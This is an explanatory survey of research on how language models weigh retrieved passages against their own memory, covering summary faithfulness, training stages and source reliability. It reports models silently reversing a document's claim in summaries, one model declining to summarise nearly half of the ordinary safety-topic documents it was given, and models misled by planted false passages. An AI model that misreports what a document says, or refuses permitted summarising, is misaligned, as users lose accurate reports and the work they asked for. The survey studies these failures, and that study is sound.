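Summarising is the clearest case for following the text, but models still fail at it when a document contradicts what they have learned. Zahraei and colleagues measured this failure with FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template, averaging 264 words, and differ only in the claim it presents as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the first document states that the Earth orbits the Sun and the second that the Sun orbits the Earth.

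Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics, such as false health advice and social stereotypes, and 248 cover plain facts and mathematics. The other 306 cover contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. These questions serve as a control, because a model is unlikely to have learned a firm answer that the document could contradict.

Each model wrote a one-sentence summary of every document. A second language model then sorted the summaries into eight categories, two of which count as faithful. In one, the summary reports the claim unchanged. In the other, it reports the claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. On a sample of 100 summaries, the second model's verdict of faithful or unfaithful always matched the majority of five human annotators. The main measure is

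$$\text{gap} = F_{\text{agree}} - F_{\text{contradict}},$$

where $F_{\text{agree}}$ is the percentage of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with what the model has learned, and $F_{\text{contradict}}$ is the percentage when the claim contradicts it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0 percent of the agreeing documents faithfully and 66.7 percent of the contradicting ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points.

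That was the largest gap among the 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models) tested, some of which came from intermediate stages of training. The smallest was 3.8 points, for a version of the open model Tulu 3 8B fine-tuned without safety data. GPT-4o's gap was 20.5 points and DeepSeek-V3's was 15.8. On the contested questions, every model's gap was within four points of zero, so the models could summarise such documents well enough when nothing in them clashed with a firm belief. The average gap was 30.7 points on safety topics and 16.8 on facts and mathematics. The second figure matters more for retrieval recipes, which mostly edit ordinary facts.

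The commercial results describe older models, because Zahraei and colleagues queried them in May 2026 and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer ones since. In a related experiment, the researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but both returned empty or unusable responses.

Some of the unfaithful summaries are less troubling than others. The scoring counts a summary as unfaithful if it says a study "claims" something where the document has "confirmed", although a careful journalist might make the same change. It was also reasonable to treat the documents as suspect, since Zahraei and colleagues had invented all the studies in them, but the prompt asked only for a summary. When they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it often described a document as fabricated, and only 10.3 percent of its summaries of contradicting documents were faithful. It also treated documents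 whose claims were true as suspect, and summarised 42.4 percent of them faithfully.

Reasoning first also widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

A summary that reverses a document's claim without saying so is much harder to excuse. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o's summary said the study had found evidence refuting that claim. Someone using the model to screen articles for misinformation would conclude that the article was sound.

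### What preference training changes

Tulu 3 and another open family, OLMo 3, come with checkpoints from each training stage, so Zahraei and colleagues could trace when the gap appears. Both families are trained with supervised fine-tuning on written responses, then DPO (the preference training behind Context-DPO), then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The table shows the gap in percentage points after each stage.

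| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled with preference training in every model, and the last stage did little to close it. The errors also became harder to notice. On safety topics, silent reversals rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent of Tulu 3 70B's summaries of contradicting documents, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. For Tulu 3 8B, silent reversals rose from 10.1 to 37.8 percent. Other models' failures are easier for the user to see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 1.3 percent of the contradicting safety documents and declined to summarise 46.6 percent.

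Silent reversals may be rarer outside the laboratory. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Under the plain prompt, between 37.2 and 45.7 percent of the summaries were unfaithful, but most of these only softened the claim. Across all the tests with these posts, 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim. The posts have no truthful counterparts, so this test can't show how much of the unfaithfulness comes from disagreement with the claim.

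Measurements show that the gap grows during preference training, but the cause is less certain. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference pairs penalise faithful summaries of false or harmful claims, because raters judge these summaries by whether they are harmless and helpful. The model would then learn that repeating such a claim is penalised more than misreporting a document.

To test the role of safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the Tulu 3 recipe twice, once on the full data and once without the examples that a language model had classified as safety-related. They resampled the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. After preference training, the average score on safety tests was 80.1 with the safety data and 48.4 without it. The gap changed much less, as these figures in percentage points show.

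| Documents | Fine-tuned, all data | Fine-tuned, no safety data | After DPO, all data | After DPO, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Safety topics | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the final gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, less than a fifth of its size, and widened the gap on facts and mathematics by 4.2 points. Preference training added 12.1 points to the overall gap with the safety data and 11.5 without it. Safety examples therefore contribute to the gap on safety topics but account for little of the overall effect of preference training. The classifier may have missed some safety examples, which would make their effect look smaller than it is. Zahraei and colleagues call safety supervision a primary driver on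 safety topics, a stronger conclusion than these numbers support.

Zahraei and colleagues also gave the Tulu 3 reward model (a network that scores responses) pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers built from templates. It preferred the faithful answer in 97.4 percent of pairs on contested questions, 78.6 percent on safety topics, and only 23.1 percent on false statements of plain fact. Its usual preference for the unfaithful answer on false statements works like a reject label on a task that calls for reporting. This result fits the proposed cause, but it comes from 52 facts, and the model showed the opposite preference on safety topics. When the researchers used real model responses instead of templates, faithful responses on safety topics scored slightly lower than unfaithful ones, though not always by more than chance.

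Zahraei and colleagues repeated only the DPO stage for Tulu 3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response faithfully summarized a false or harmful claim. This reduced the gap from 21.6 points in the released model to 10.7. They didn't check whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

### Asking for a faithful report

If models correct documents because they misread the request, a clearer request should stop them. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report "ONLY what the document states" and to leave out any knowledge or opinion about whether the claim was true. They tested fifteen models this way. The table shows the percentage of contradicting documents that six of these models summarised faithfully.

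| Model | Plain request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 86.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2 | 68.0 |

The median improvement across all fifteen models was 8.8 points. The instruction removed most of the problem for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but four models got worse and one stayed the same. Gemma 3 12B got worse because it had often reported a stereotype and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful, and the instruction ruled out disclaimers. Its share of faithful summaries on documents about social groups fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent.

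On plain facts, 73.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were faithful with or without the instruction. GPT-4o still produced some silent reversals, including the one about nuclear radiation.

Another experiment, which used questions, gave a similar result. The models had to answer "What does this study conclude about" a given topic, using only the document and not their own knowledge. Although the question was clearly about the document, the 19 open checkpoints still had an average gap of 30.6 points on safety topics and 9.5 on facts and mathematics. Stating the request clearly therefore helps many models, but some still correct the document even when the user's intent is clear.

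### Three instructions and nine targets

Users may want something between a pure report and a pure answer from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three instructions:

- **Context-exclusive.** Use only the supplied passages, "even if the knowledge is INCORRECT", and reply "I don't know" if none is relevant.
- **Context-first.** Use the passages if they are relevant, even if they are incorrect, and otherwise answer from memory.
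- **Memory-first.** Answer from memory if certain, and otherwise use the passages.

They combined each instruction with passages that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question. The Warsaw Pact question would have these targets for a model that remembers the true answer:

| Instruction | Passage naming Hungary | Passage naming Russia | Irrelevant passages |
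|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | Hungary | Russia | "I don't know" |
| Context-first | Hungary | Russia | Hungary |
| Memory-first | Hungary | Hungary | Hungary |

The middle column contains both follow and reject labels, but they don't conflict because the instruction shows which one applies. The context-first order is nearly the same as the one KAFT trains into a model, but here the user can choose a different order for each question.

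Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen2.5 without further training. The questions came from two existing datasets, HotpotQA and DisentQA, and a new one called URAQ. To make URAQ, they had GPT-4o-mini write simple facts, alter them, and compose a question that took four reasoning steps and had a different answer for each version of the fact. They kept only questions whose underlying fact all four models knew. Each input contained at most one relevant passage, among up to 999 others.

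Under the strictest score, a question counts as correct only if the model answers correctly in all nine cells of the table. No model reached 50 percent on any dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes scored close to zero. The larger model in each family scored higher, by up to 37.7 points.

A model can follow most instructions and still get a strict score below 50 percent, because the score counts a question only if all nine cells are right. If a model were right in each cell 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right on only $0.9^9 \approx 39$ percent of questions. To reach 50 percent, it would need about 93 percent in each cell. Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so this calculation is only a guide to how reliable a model must be before a user can switch between instructions with confidence.

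Some failures occurred even when the passage agreed with the model's memory and all three instructions therefore had the same target answer. In those cases, the context-exclusive instruction lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA by up to 12.1 points. Wu and colleagues examined 100 questions that this model had answered correctly under another instruction but not under this one, and it had replied "I don't know" to 84 of them. An instruction that permits a model to abstain can lead it to do so even when the passage contains the answer.

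The wording also changed how the models handled conflicts. Context-exclusive and context-first have the same target when the passage contradicts the model's memory. On HotpotQA, though, the Qwen models were up to nearly 20 points more accurate in such conflicts with the context-exclusive instruction than with the context-first one, while the Llama models were up to 10.2 points less accurate. A developer can't assume that two instructions with the same target will work equally well, or that a prompt tuned on one family of models will suit another.

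The memory-first score is also harder to interpret outside URAQ, because the instruction depends on whether the model is certain, and the researchers had less control there over what each model knew. A model that is unsure where the Pact was dissolved follows the instruction by answering "Russia", but could lose the point.

### Opposite instructions for the same passage

Training can make a model more responsive to such instructions. Minder and colleagues built a training set in which every question and passage appears twice, with opposite instructions and opposite targets. For the edited Warsaw Pact passage, the two examples would be:

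| Passage | Instruction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Names Russia | Only listen to the context | Russia |
| Names Russia | Ignore the context | Hungary |

Without the instructions, this would be the contradictory training set from the earlier derivation, with follow labels on half of the copies and a minimum loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The instructions reduce that minimum to zero. A model can't predict the label from the passage's style or the question's difficulty, because both are the same in the two examples.

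The score counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both answers right. Let $S$ be the set of test pairs, $q$ the question, $c$ the passage, $a_c$ the passage's answer and $a_0$ the answer without a passage. Let $M(q, c, w)$ be the model's answer under instruction $w$. Then

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c)\in S} \mathbb{1}\bigl[M(q,c,\text{listen}) = a_c\bigr]\;\mathbb{1}\bigl[M(q,c,\text{ignore}) = a_0\bigr],$$

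where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that always follows the passage gets half of the individual answers right, but its pair accuracy is zero. So is that of a model that always answers from memory. This solves the problem with FaithEval and RGB, each of which a model could pass by always using the same source.

The passages came from Fakepedia, a collection of machine-written paragraphs that support false answers about Wikipedia facts. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using 2,048 examples for Llama. On new questions of the same kind, their pair accuracy was 85 to 95 percent. Llama reached about 88 percent without fine-tuning when the prompt contained ten worked examples. Models can evidently learn to use an explicit instruction.

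The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. One test required an extra step of reasoning, such as inferring that Tunis is in France from a passage that places London in France and Tunis in the same country as London. The fine-tuned Llama model lost a little accuracy on this test, and the model that relied on worked examples lost much more. Both did far worse on arithmetic. For example, given a passage stating that 5 = 9, the answer to (5 + 1)/2 is 5 if the model accepts the premise and 3 if it doesn't. Minder and colleagues observe that models are generally better at following a passage when they can copy the answer from it.

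Some versions of the training set replaced the instruction sentence with a number, using "Context weight: 1" to tell the model to answer from the passage and "Context weight: 0" to answer from memory. A model trained on the numbers could also follow the sentences, but a model trained on the sentences did poorly with the numbers.

### A single direction that switches the source

Minder and colleagues then looked for where in the network the choice between passage and memory takes effect. They compared runs that had the same passage and question but opposite instructions. At each layer, a language model represents each word piece as a list of numbers, called its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying part of the activations at layers 12 to 16 from one run into the other was enough to change the answer from the passage's to the remembered one, or back.

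They next searched for a single direction in the activations at layer 16 that carries the choice. Let $h$ be the activations at the last word piece of the prompt and $u$ a direction of length 1. The program swapped the component of $h$ along $u$ between the two runs, and it adjusted $u$ until the swap reliably changed the answer. After that, the researchers could drop the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

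$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + k\,u,$$

with $k = 6$ for the passage and $k = -6$ for memory. If $u$ pointed along the first of two coordinates and $h$ were $(2, 5)$, the result would be $(6, 5)$ or $(-6, 5)$. Everything except the one component stays the same.

With no instruction in the prompt, this switch gave the fine-tuned Llama model a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent with written instructions. The same direction gave 73 percent in the version of Llama that had never trained on the task, well above what written instructions achieved in that model. Gemma and Mistral each have a similar direction of their own. In models that performed the task better, the two instructions also differed more along the direction.

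These results suggest that ordinary training already gives a model a way to choose between the passage and its memory, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it when to use each. Training on only follow labels, or only reject labels, might then just teach the model to always use the same source. That would explain why such training leaves stored knowledge largely intact, but Minder and colleagues didn't test this.

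A developer who sets the switch by hand still has to decide which way to set it. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have the model decide for itself, and they name retrieval as a setting where this would be especially useful.

### What an instruction leaves open

Follow and reject labels could coexist in one dataset if every training example stated which source to use. Stating the source works well for products whose users all want the same thing. For example, the developer of a contract-review tool can write once, in the system prompt, that answers must come from the document even where its terms are unusual or mistaken.

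Users of a general assistant want different things, and many type only a question. Suppose users attach a report and ask how many people a flood displaced, and 30 percent want the report's figure while 70 percent want the true one. If the two figures differ and the model gives only one, at least 30 percent of these users won't get the figure they want, whichever label the model trained on. Phrases such as "according to this report" would help the model infer which figure a user wants, as would knowing whether the user attached the document or a search component fetched it. However, Wu and colleagues always state the priority in the prompt, and Minder and colleagues omit it mainly when they set the switch by hand. Their results show that models can act on a stated preference, but they don't show how well models can infer an unstated one.

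Even a stated preference can be unclear. "Use the context" may mean "tell me what this document states", as the editor would intend, or "I trust this document", as the employee would. If the document is wrong, only the editor still wants its claim. Wu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by adding that the model must use the passage even if it is incorrect, but few people would write that in an ordinary request. A developer who tells a web-search assistant to answer from the search results probably wants to stop it from inventing things, but would not want it to repeat a page claiming that antibiotics cure influenza.

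Telling a model to ignore the context is also different from asking it for the truth. The passages in the Fakepedia data support false answers, so ignoring them normally leads to the true answer. But when a staff directory lists the new finance director and the model remembers the previous one, the same instruction produces the wrong name.

A user could ask for the true answer, whatever the documents state. This would rule out merely reporting what the passage says, but it would leave open whether the model should follow the passage. The employee and the person asking about antibiotics both want the truth, but the employee needs the model to accept a passage that contradicts its memory, while the other person needs it to reject one.

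## When is the passage more likely to be right than the model's memory?

When a user wants the true answer and the passage disagrees with the model's memory, the model should choose whichever is more likely to be right.

### A rule for conflicts

Let $p$ be the probability that the passage's answer is true and $m$ the probability that the remembered answer is true. Assume that the two make errors independently, that each question has one true answer, and that two wrong answers are never the same. The passage and the memory then agree only when both are right, so they conflict with probability $1 - pm$. Within those conflicts,

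$$P(\text{passage right}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{1-pm}, \qquad P(\text{memory right}) = \frac{m(1-p)}{1-pm}.$$

The first is larger when $p - pm > m - pm$, which simplifies to $p > m$. The table shows this comparison for a model whose memory is right 80 percent of the time.

| | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a conflict | 28% | 52% |
| Conflicts in which the passage is right | 64% | 23% |
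| Conflicts in which the memory is right | 29% | 62% |
| Conflicts in which neither is right | 7% | 15% |

A passage that is right 90 percent of the time overall is right in only 64 percent of conflicts, because disagreement with a good memory is evidence that the passage is wrong. In both columns, even the better choice is wrong in more than a third of conflicts, which is a reason to tell the user about the disagreement.

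The assumption about wrong answers affects the percentages but not the rule. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the last row doesn't apply and the passage is right in 69 or 27 percent of conflicts.

Errors do more damage when they are correlated, for example because the model learned a false claim from the same web pages that the search now returns. Comparing $p$ with $m$ still works, because the cases where both sources are right cancel out, leaving $p - m$ equal to the chance that only the passage is right minus the chance that only the memory is. But the percentages can change a lot. With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.8$, both sources are wrong on 2 percent of questions if their errors are independent, and on 10 percent if the passage is wrong only where the memory is wrong too. If they also give the same wrong answer, they don't conflict and the rule can't help.

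The memory's average accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose the memory is right on 98 percent of half the questions and 62 percent of the other half, for an average of 80 percent, while $p$ is 0.9 for both halves. Always following the passage gives 90 percent accuracy. Using memory for the first half and the passage for the second gives 94 percent, but the model needs an estimate of $m$ for each question to do this.

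### The error rate in the training data

In a counterfactual example the passage is false, so $p$ is zero. Follow recipes still use the passage's answer as the label, as if $p$ were 1, and reject recipes never do. Neither set of examples shows how often a real retrieved passage is right when it contradicts the model.

Adding true passages doesn't solve this by itself, because the researchers choose the proportions. Knowledgeable-R1 trains on half true and half false passages and rewards the true answer. Suppose $m$ is 0.8 and the model can't tell the edited passages from the others. With $p = 0.5$, the passage is right in 17 percent of conflicts and the memory in 67 percent, so the reward teaches the model to trust its memory. If a developer then connects the model to a collection where $p$ is 0.9, trusting memory in a conflict usually gives the wrong answer. The passage is more likely to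 be right than the memory when the share of false passages is below $1 - m$, here 20 percent.

CANOE uses the same proportions but always rewards the passage's answer, so training never rewards its model for rejecting a passage. Hong and colleagues accounted for the error rate more carefully than most, training a separate model for each share of altered passages.

### Why an update can look like a falsehood

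Bi and colleagues ask who the head of state of Bobby Moore's country is. The correct answer changed in September 2022, when Charles III succeeded Elizabeth II, but a model trained on text from before then answers "Elizabeth II" from memory. That memory conflicts both with a passage that correctly names Charles III and with one that falsely names Željko Komšić. The model's confidence in "Elizabeth II" is the same in both cases, because it reflects how consistently the training text named her.

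The model may have learned that Charles was the heir and that Komšić is a Bosnian politician, which would make one change much more plausible than the other. But a model often can't predict who will win an election or become a company's next finance director, and a false page can contain a plausible name.

The rule therefore needs the probability that the remembered answer is true now, which can be lower than the probability that the model learned it correctly. Suppose a model is 98 percent likely to have learned who held an office, and 30 percent of such offices have changed hands since its training. Then $m$ is $0.98 \times 0.7 \approx 0.69$, and a passage with $p = 0.9$ is right in about 74 percent of conflicts. The country where officials dissolved the Warsaw Pact can't change, so $m$ stays at 0.98 and a passage with the same $p$ is right in only about 15 percent of conflicts. If the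 purpose of a follow label is to prepare the model for updated facts, the Warsaw Pact passage is a poor example to put it on.

When a page is newer than the model's training data, there is more reason to doubt the model's memory of facts that could have changed. But the date doesn't make the page itself more reliable, since a false page can be just as recent.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, the paper that introduces Knowledgeable-R1, calls this risk "overcorrection". It gives the example of a country with a new capital, where the model should trust the passage because it is more current. Knowledgeable-R1 addresses the risk with the extra weight on answers written with the passage. That weight applies to all questions, whether or not the fact could have changed.

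Some 2026 results suggest that errors about time are hard to catch. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* breaks down Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by the way a language model had altered the passages:

| Method | Swapped name | Shifted time |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 50.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 58.4% | 68.8% |
| Prompt to override passages that contradict established facts | 79.3% | 70.0% |
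| CDD | 88.0% | 71.3% |

Both the prompt and CDD helped a lot with swapped names, but their gains on shifted times were within the margin of error. The results don't show how well Gemini relies on memory, because it answered fewer than half of these questions without a passage. Most of the 88 percent must have come from information that remained in the altered text. The test also contains no true updates, so it can't show how often the same prompts would make the model reject them.

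### How models weighed conflicts in 2024

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how models choose between a retrieved passage and their own memory. They collected about 1,300 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the passage by different amounts. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and a name such as Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

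GPT-4o gave the passage's false answer 61 percent of the time when only the model's memory was right, compared with 31 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Both models followed the passage about 90 percent of the time when only the passage was right, so Opus was better at telling the two situations apart, not just less willing to follow passages.

The models were less likely to follow a passage when its error was large. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, although the reference answer was 30. It accepted a passage that gave 30 and one that gave 45, but kept to 20 when the passage gave 3 or 300. A model that doubts extreme values can avoid absurd mistakes and still accept a plausible overdose. Doubting extreme values also wouldn't help with questions about who holds an office, because a true successor's name can differ from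 the old one as much as a false name does.

The other was the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer when it had no passage. When confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the rate at which the model followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, and keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher among answers of its kind. It raised GPT-4o's average score from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, with equal weight given to cases where only the memory is right and cases where only the passage is. The correction cut the rate of following a false passage from 61 to 21 percent, but raised the rate of sticking with a wrong memory from 4 to 17 percent. At those rates, it reduces wrong choices only if the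 passage is right in fewer than about three quarters of the cases where just one of the two is right. With $m = 0.8$, a collection with $p = 0.9$ falls just below that limit and one with $p = 0.95$ is above it. Wu and colleagues caution that their dataset contains more errors than real retrieval would.

### Training a model to choose

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, trained a model to choose between the passage and its memory. Their method, CR-DPO, uses the preference training behind Context-DPO, but the preferred source varies. If the model's memory is wrong, the researchers give it a true passage and ask it to explain why the passage is right. That explanation becomes the preferred response. They then tell the model, falsely, that its memory is right and ask it to explain why, and this explanation becomes the dispreferred response. If the memory is right,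 they use a false passage, and the explanation supporting the memory becomes the preferred one.

Every question appeared once with a true passage and once with a false one, so $p$ was 0.5 by design. Averaged over six question sets, Llama 3 8B scored 51.0 percent with an ordinary prompt to use the passage, 53.5 when prompted to reason about which source to trust, and 62.4 after CR-DPO. But CR-DPO did worse than the ordinary prompt when the passage was true. The last column below gives the share of false passages above which CR-DPO beats the ordinary prompt, calculated from the other figures.

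| Question set | True passage, before and after | False passage, before and after | Break-even share of false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 96.0 → 85.3 | 12.0 → 61.0 | 18% |
| Natural Questions | 87.3 → 76.3 | 12.0 → 36.0 | 31% |
| FreshQA | 91.3 → 70.0 | 2.7 → 29.3 | 44% |
| RedditQA | 89.8 → 87.5 | 9.7 → 71.6 | 4% |

Training a model to doubt passages reduced its accuracy with true passages most on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. Llama could answer only a third of FreshQA's questions from memory, so the passage was usually the better source, and the trained model missed many correct answers. Accuracy fell very little on RedditQA, a multiple-choice set that Huang and colleagues built from factual mistakes in real Reddit posts, probably because the model could already answer most of the questions from memory.

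The more recent Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE make the same kind of choice without losing accuracy on true passages. However, their ConFiQA tests use deliberately edited facts rather than mistakes people made.

### Misinformation that people wrote

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built the RAGuard dataset from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had judged each claim, and the researchers kept those they could class as true or false. They searched Reddit for related posts and had GPT-4 judge each claim from one post at a time. They labelled a post supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated if GPT-4 considered the post irrelevant. Of 16,331 posts, 16.4 percent were supporting, 11.1 percent misleading and 72.5 percent unrelated.

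So about 60 percent of the posts relevant to a claim led to the right verdict. If $p$ is 60 percent, the rule predicts that following the posts will hurt any model that is right more often than that without them. Seven of the eight models were right more than 60 percent of the time without the posts, but all eight did worse with retrieval, including the exception, the small OLMo 1B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5 percent to 70.1 with one retrieved post and 68.6 with five, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 63.7 percent to 62.8 with one and 63.1 with five.

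The fit is only rough, because the 60 percent figure depends on how well GPT-4 read the posts as well as on the posts themselves. GPT-4 may have reached some of the right verdicts from memory, and some posts misled it only because it misread them. In one case the claim was about 2010 and the post was about the start of the COVID pandemic, so the two didn't conflict. In a small test with 64 examples, two people with little political knowledge did better with the posts than without them. A careful reader could apparently get more from the same posts than GPT-4 did, which would raise the effective $p$.

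Misleading posts can't explain all of the lost accuracy either. When Zeng and colleagues supplied the posts linked to each claim instead of searching for them, Claude's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent. With only the misleading posts, it was 36.0 percent. About 30 percent of the claims had a misleading post, so if those posts had caused all of the loss, Claude would have scored about 63 percent. The rest of the loss must have another cause, such as unrelated posts or replies that gave neither permitted verdict, which counted as wrong.

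Health questions give a cleaner comparison because expert assessors, not a model, had judged the documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models one document at a time, either helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical consensus). They used 22 questions about COVID treatments and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The last column, again calculated from the others, is the share of helpful documents above which retrieval improves accuracy.

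| Questions and model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Break-even share of helpful documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health, GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 85% |
| General health, GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 69% |
| COVID, GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 64% |
| COVID, GPT-5 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 42% |

With so few questions, the scores without documents are uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the break-even shares are rough. But the drop with harmful documents on general health is far too large to be chance. A model that answers more than four in five questions correctly without documents can still be wrong most of the time when given a harmful one. GPT-4.1's accuracy with harmful documents on general health also depended on the user's wording. It was 50.9 percent when the question assumed the truth and 32.6 percent when it assumed the false claim.

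The models resisted misinformation about COVID much better than misinformation about general health, although they were about equally accurate on both topics without documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained them more heavily against COVID falsehoods. The documents also came from different sources, news sites for COVID and the wider web for general health. When a language model had written a persuasive false document from scratch, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 31.1 percent even on COVID, and to 2.6 percent on general health.

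### Is confidence a good enough guide?

A model could use its confidence as an estimate of $m$, but the estimate is rough. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters trivia questions and tried to predict which answers were right. For Llama 2 13B, predictions based on the model's rating of its own answer were correct 59.9 percent of the time, barely better than the 59.1 percent from making the same prediction for every answer. Ratings worked better for some models, reaching 78.9 percent for Llama 3 8B. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations were more consistent, with the best for each model at 75 to 79 percent. Larger models may do better, since Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gained up to 24 points from reasoning about which source to trust, far more than Llama 3 8B did.

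Better calibration alone wouldn't fix this. A model is calibrated if answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a model that is right on half of a dataset and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to keep. When they improved the calibration of Llama 3 8B, its accuracy in conflicts didn't always rise. A model can also be well calibrated on facts as its training text describes them but overconfident about those that have since changed.

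Confidence also describes only the model's memory, not the passage. One simple method that Huang and colleagues tested keeps the remembered answer if the model is more than 50 percent confident and otherwise uses the passage. By the rule $p > m$, the threshold should equal $p$, so 50 percent suits their test, where half the passages are true. In a collection where 90 percent are true, the model should keep its own answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident. Even a model with well-calibrated confidence can't set that threshold without some estimate of how often similar passages are right.

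## Can the reliability of the source decide whether the model follows a passage?

A model can use the name of a source to estimate how likely a passage is to be correct. If a company's staff directory is nearly always right and an anonymous forum is often wrong, a model given each passage's source can reasonably follow the directory and reject the forum, even when both contradict its memory.

The extension of KAFT that Li and colleagues suggest for future work is an order in which some sources stand above the model's memory and others below it:

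$$\text{source 1} > \text{source 2} > \text{model's own knowledge} > \text{source 3} > \text{irrelevant passages}.$$

The edited Warsaw Pact passage would then get a follow label if it came from source 1 or 2 and a reject label if it came from source 3. The rule $p > m$ produces the same kind of order when each source has its own $p$. Suppose the staff directory is right 98 percent of the time, a newspaper 90 percent, the model's memory 80 percent and the forum 60 percent. The memory then ranks third, between the newspaper and the forum.

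The rank of the model's memory in this order depends on the question. It ranks above the newspaper when the model has a 95 percent chance of remembering the fact correctly, and below the forum when that chance is 50 percent.

### Credibility grades in the prompt

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to take account of how far each passage can be trusted, in a method they call credibility-aware generation. Each passage in the prompt has a grade of high, medium or low in front of it. For a question $x$, passages $d_i$ and grades $c_i$, the answer is

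$$y = \text{LM}\bigl([x, \{[c_i, d_i]\}]\bigr).$$

They built about 15,000 training examples from existing question-answering and dialogue datasets. A retriever scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and they sorted the scores into the three grades. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the graded passages and the true answer, and wrote an explanation that took both the content and the grades into account. This explanation became the target, so the model always learned to reach the true answer. But the training grades measured only relevance, not the reliability of the source.

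Source reliability entered only in the tests. There, Pan and colleagues combined a document's relevance $R$, its age $T$ and the reliability of its source $S$, with $R$ and $S$ on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

$$\text{Cred} = \min\Bigl(\max\bigl(R - \lfloor T/\text{threshold} \rfloor,\, 1\bigr),\; S\Bigr).$$

A highly relevant article from a reputable outlet gets a low grade if the article is two and a half times as old as the threshold, because its age lowers the relevance score from 3 to 1. A fresh, relevant article from an unreliable source also gets a 1. A document needs relevance, freshness and a reliable source to earn a high grade.

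One test used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. It mixed real news reports with false articles that GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote to support a wrong option. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when three quarters of the articles were false.

| Model | No grades | With grades |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 |
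| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
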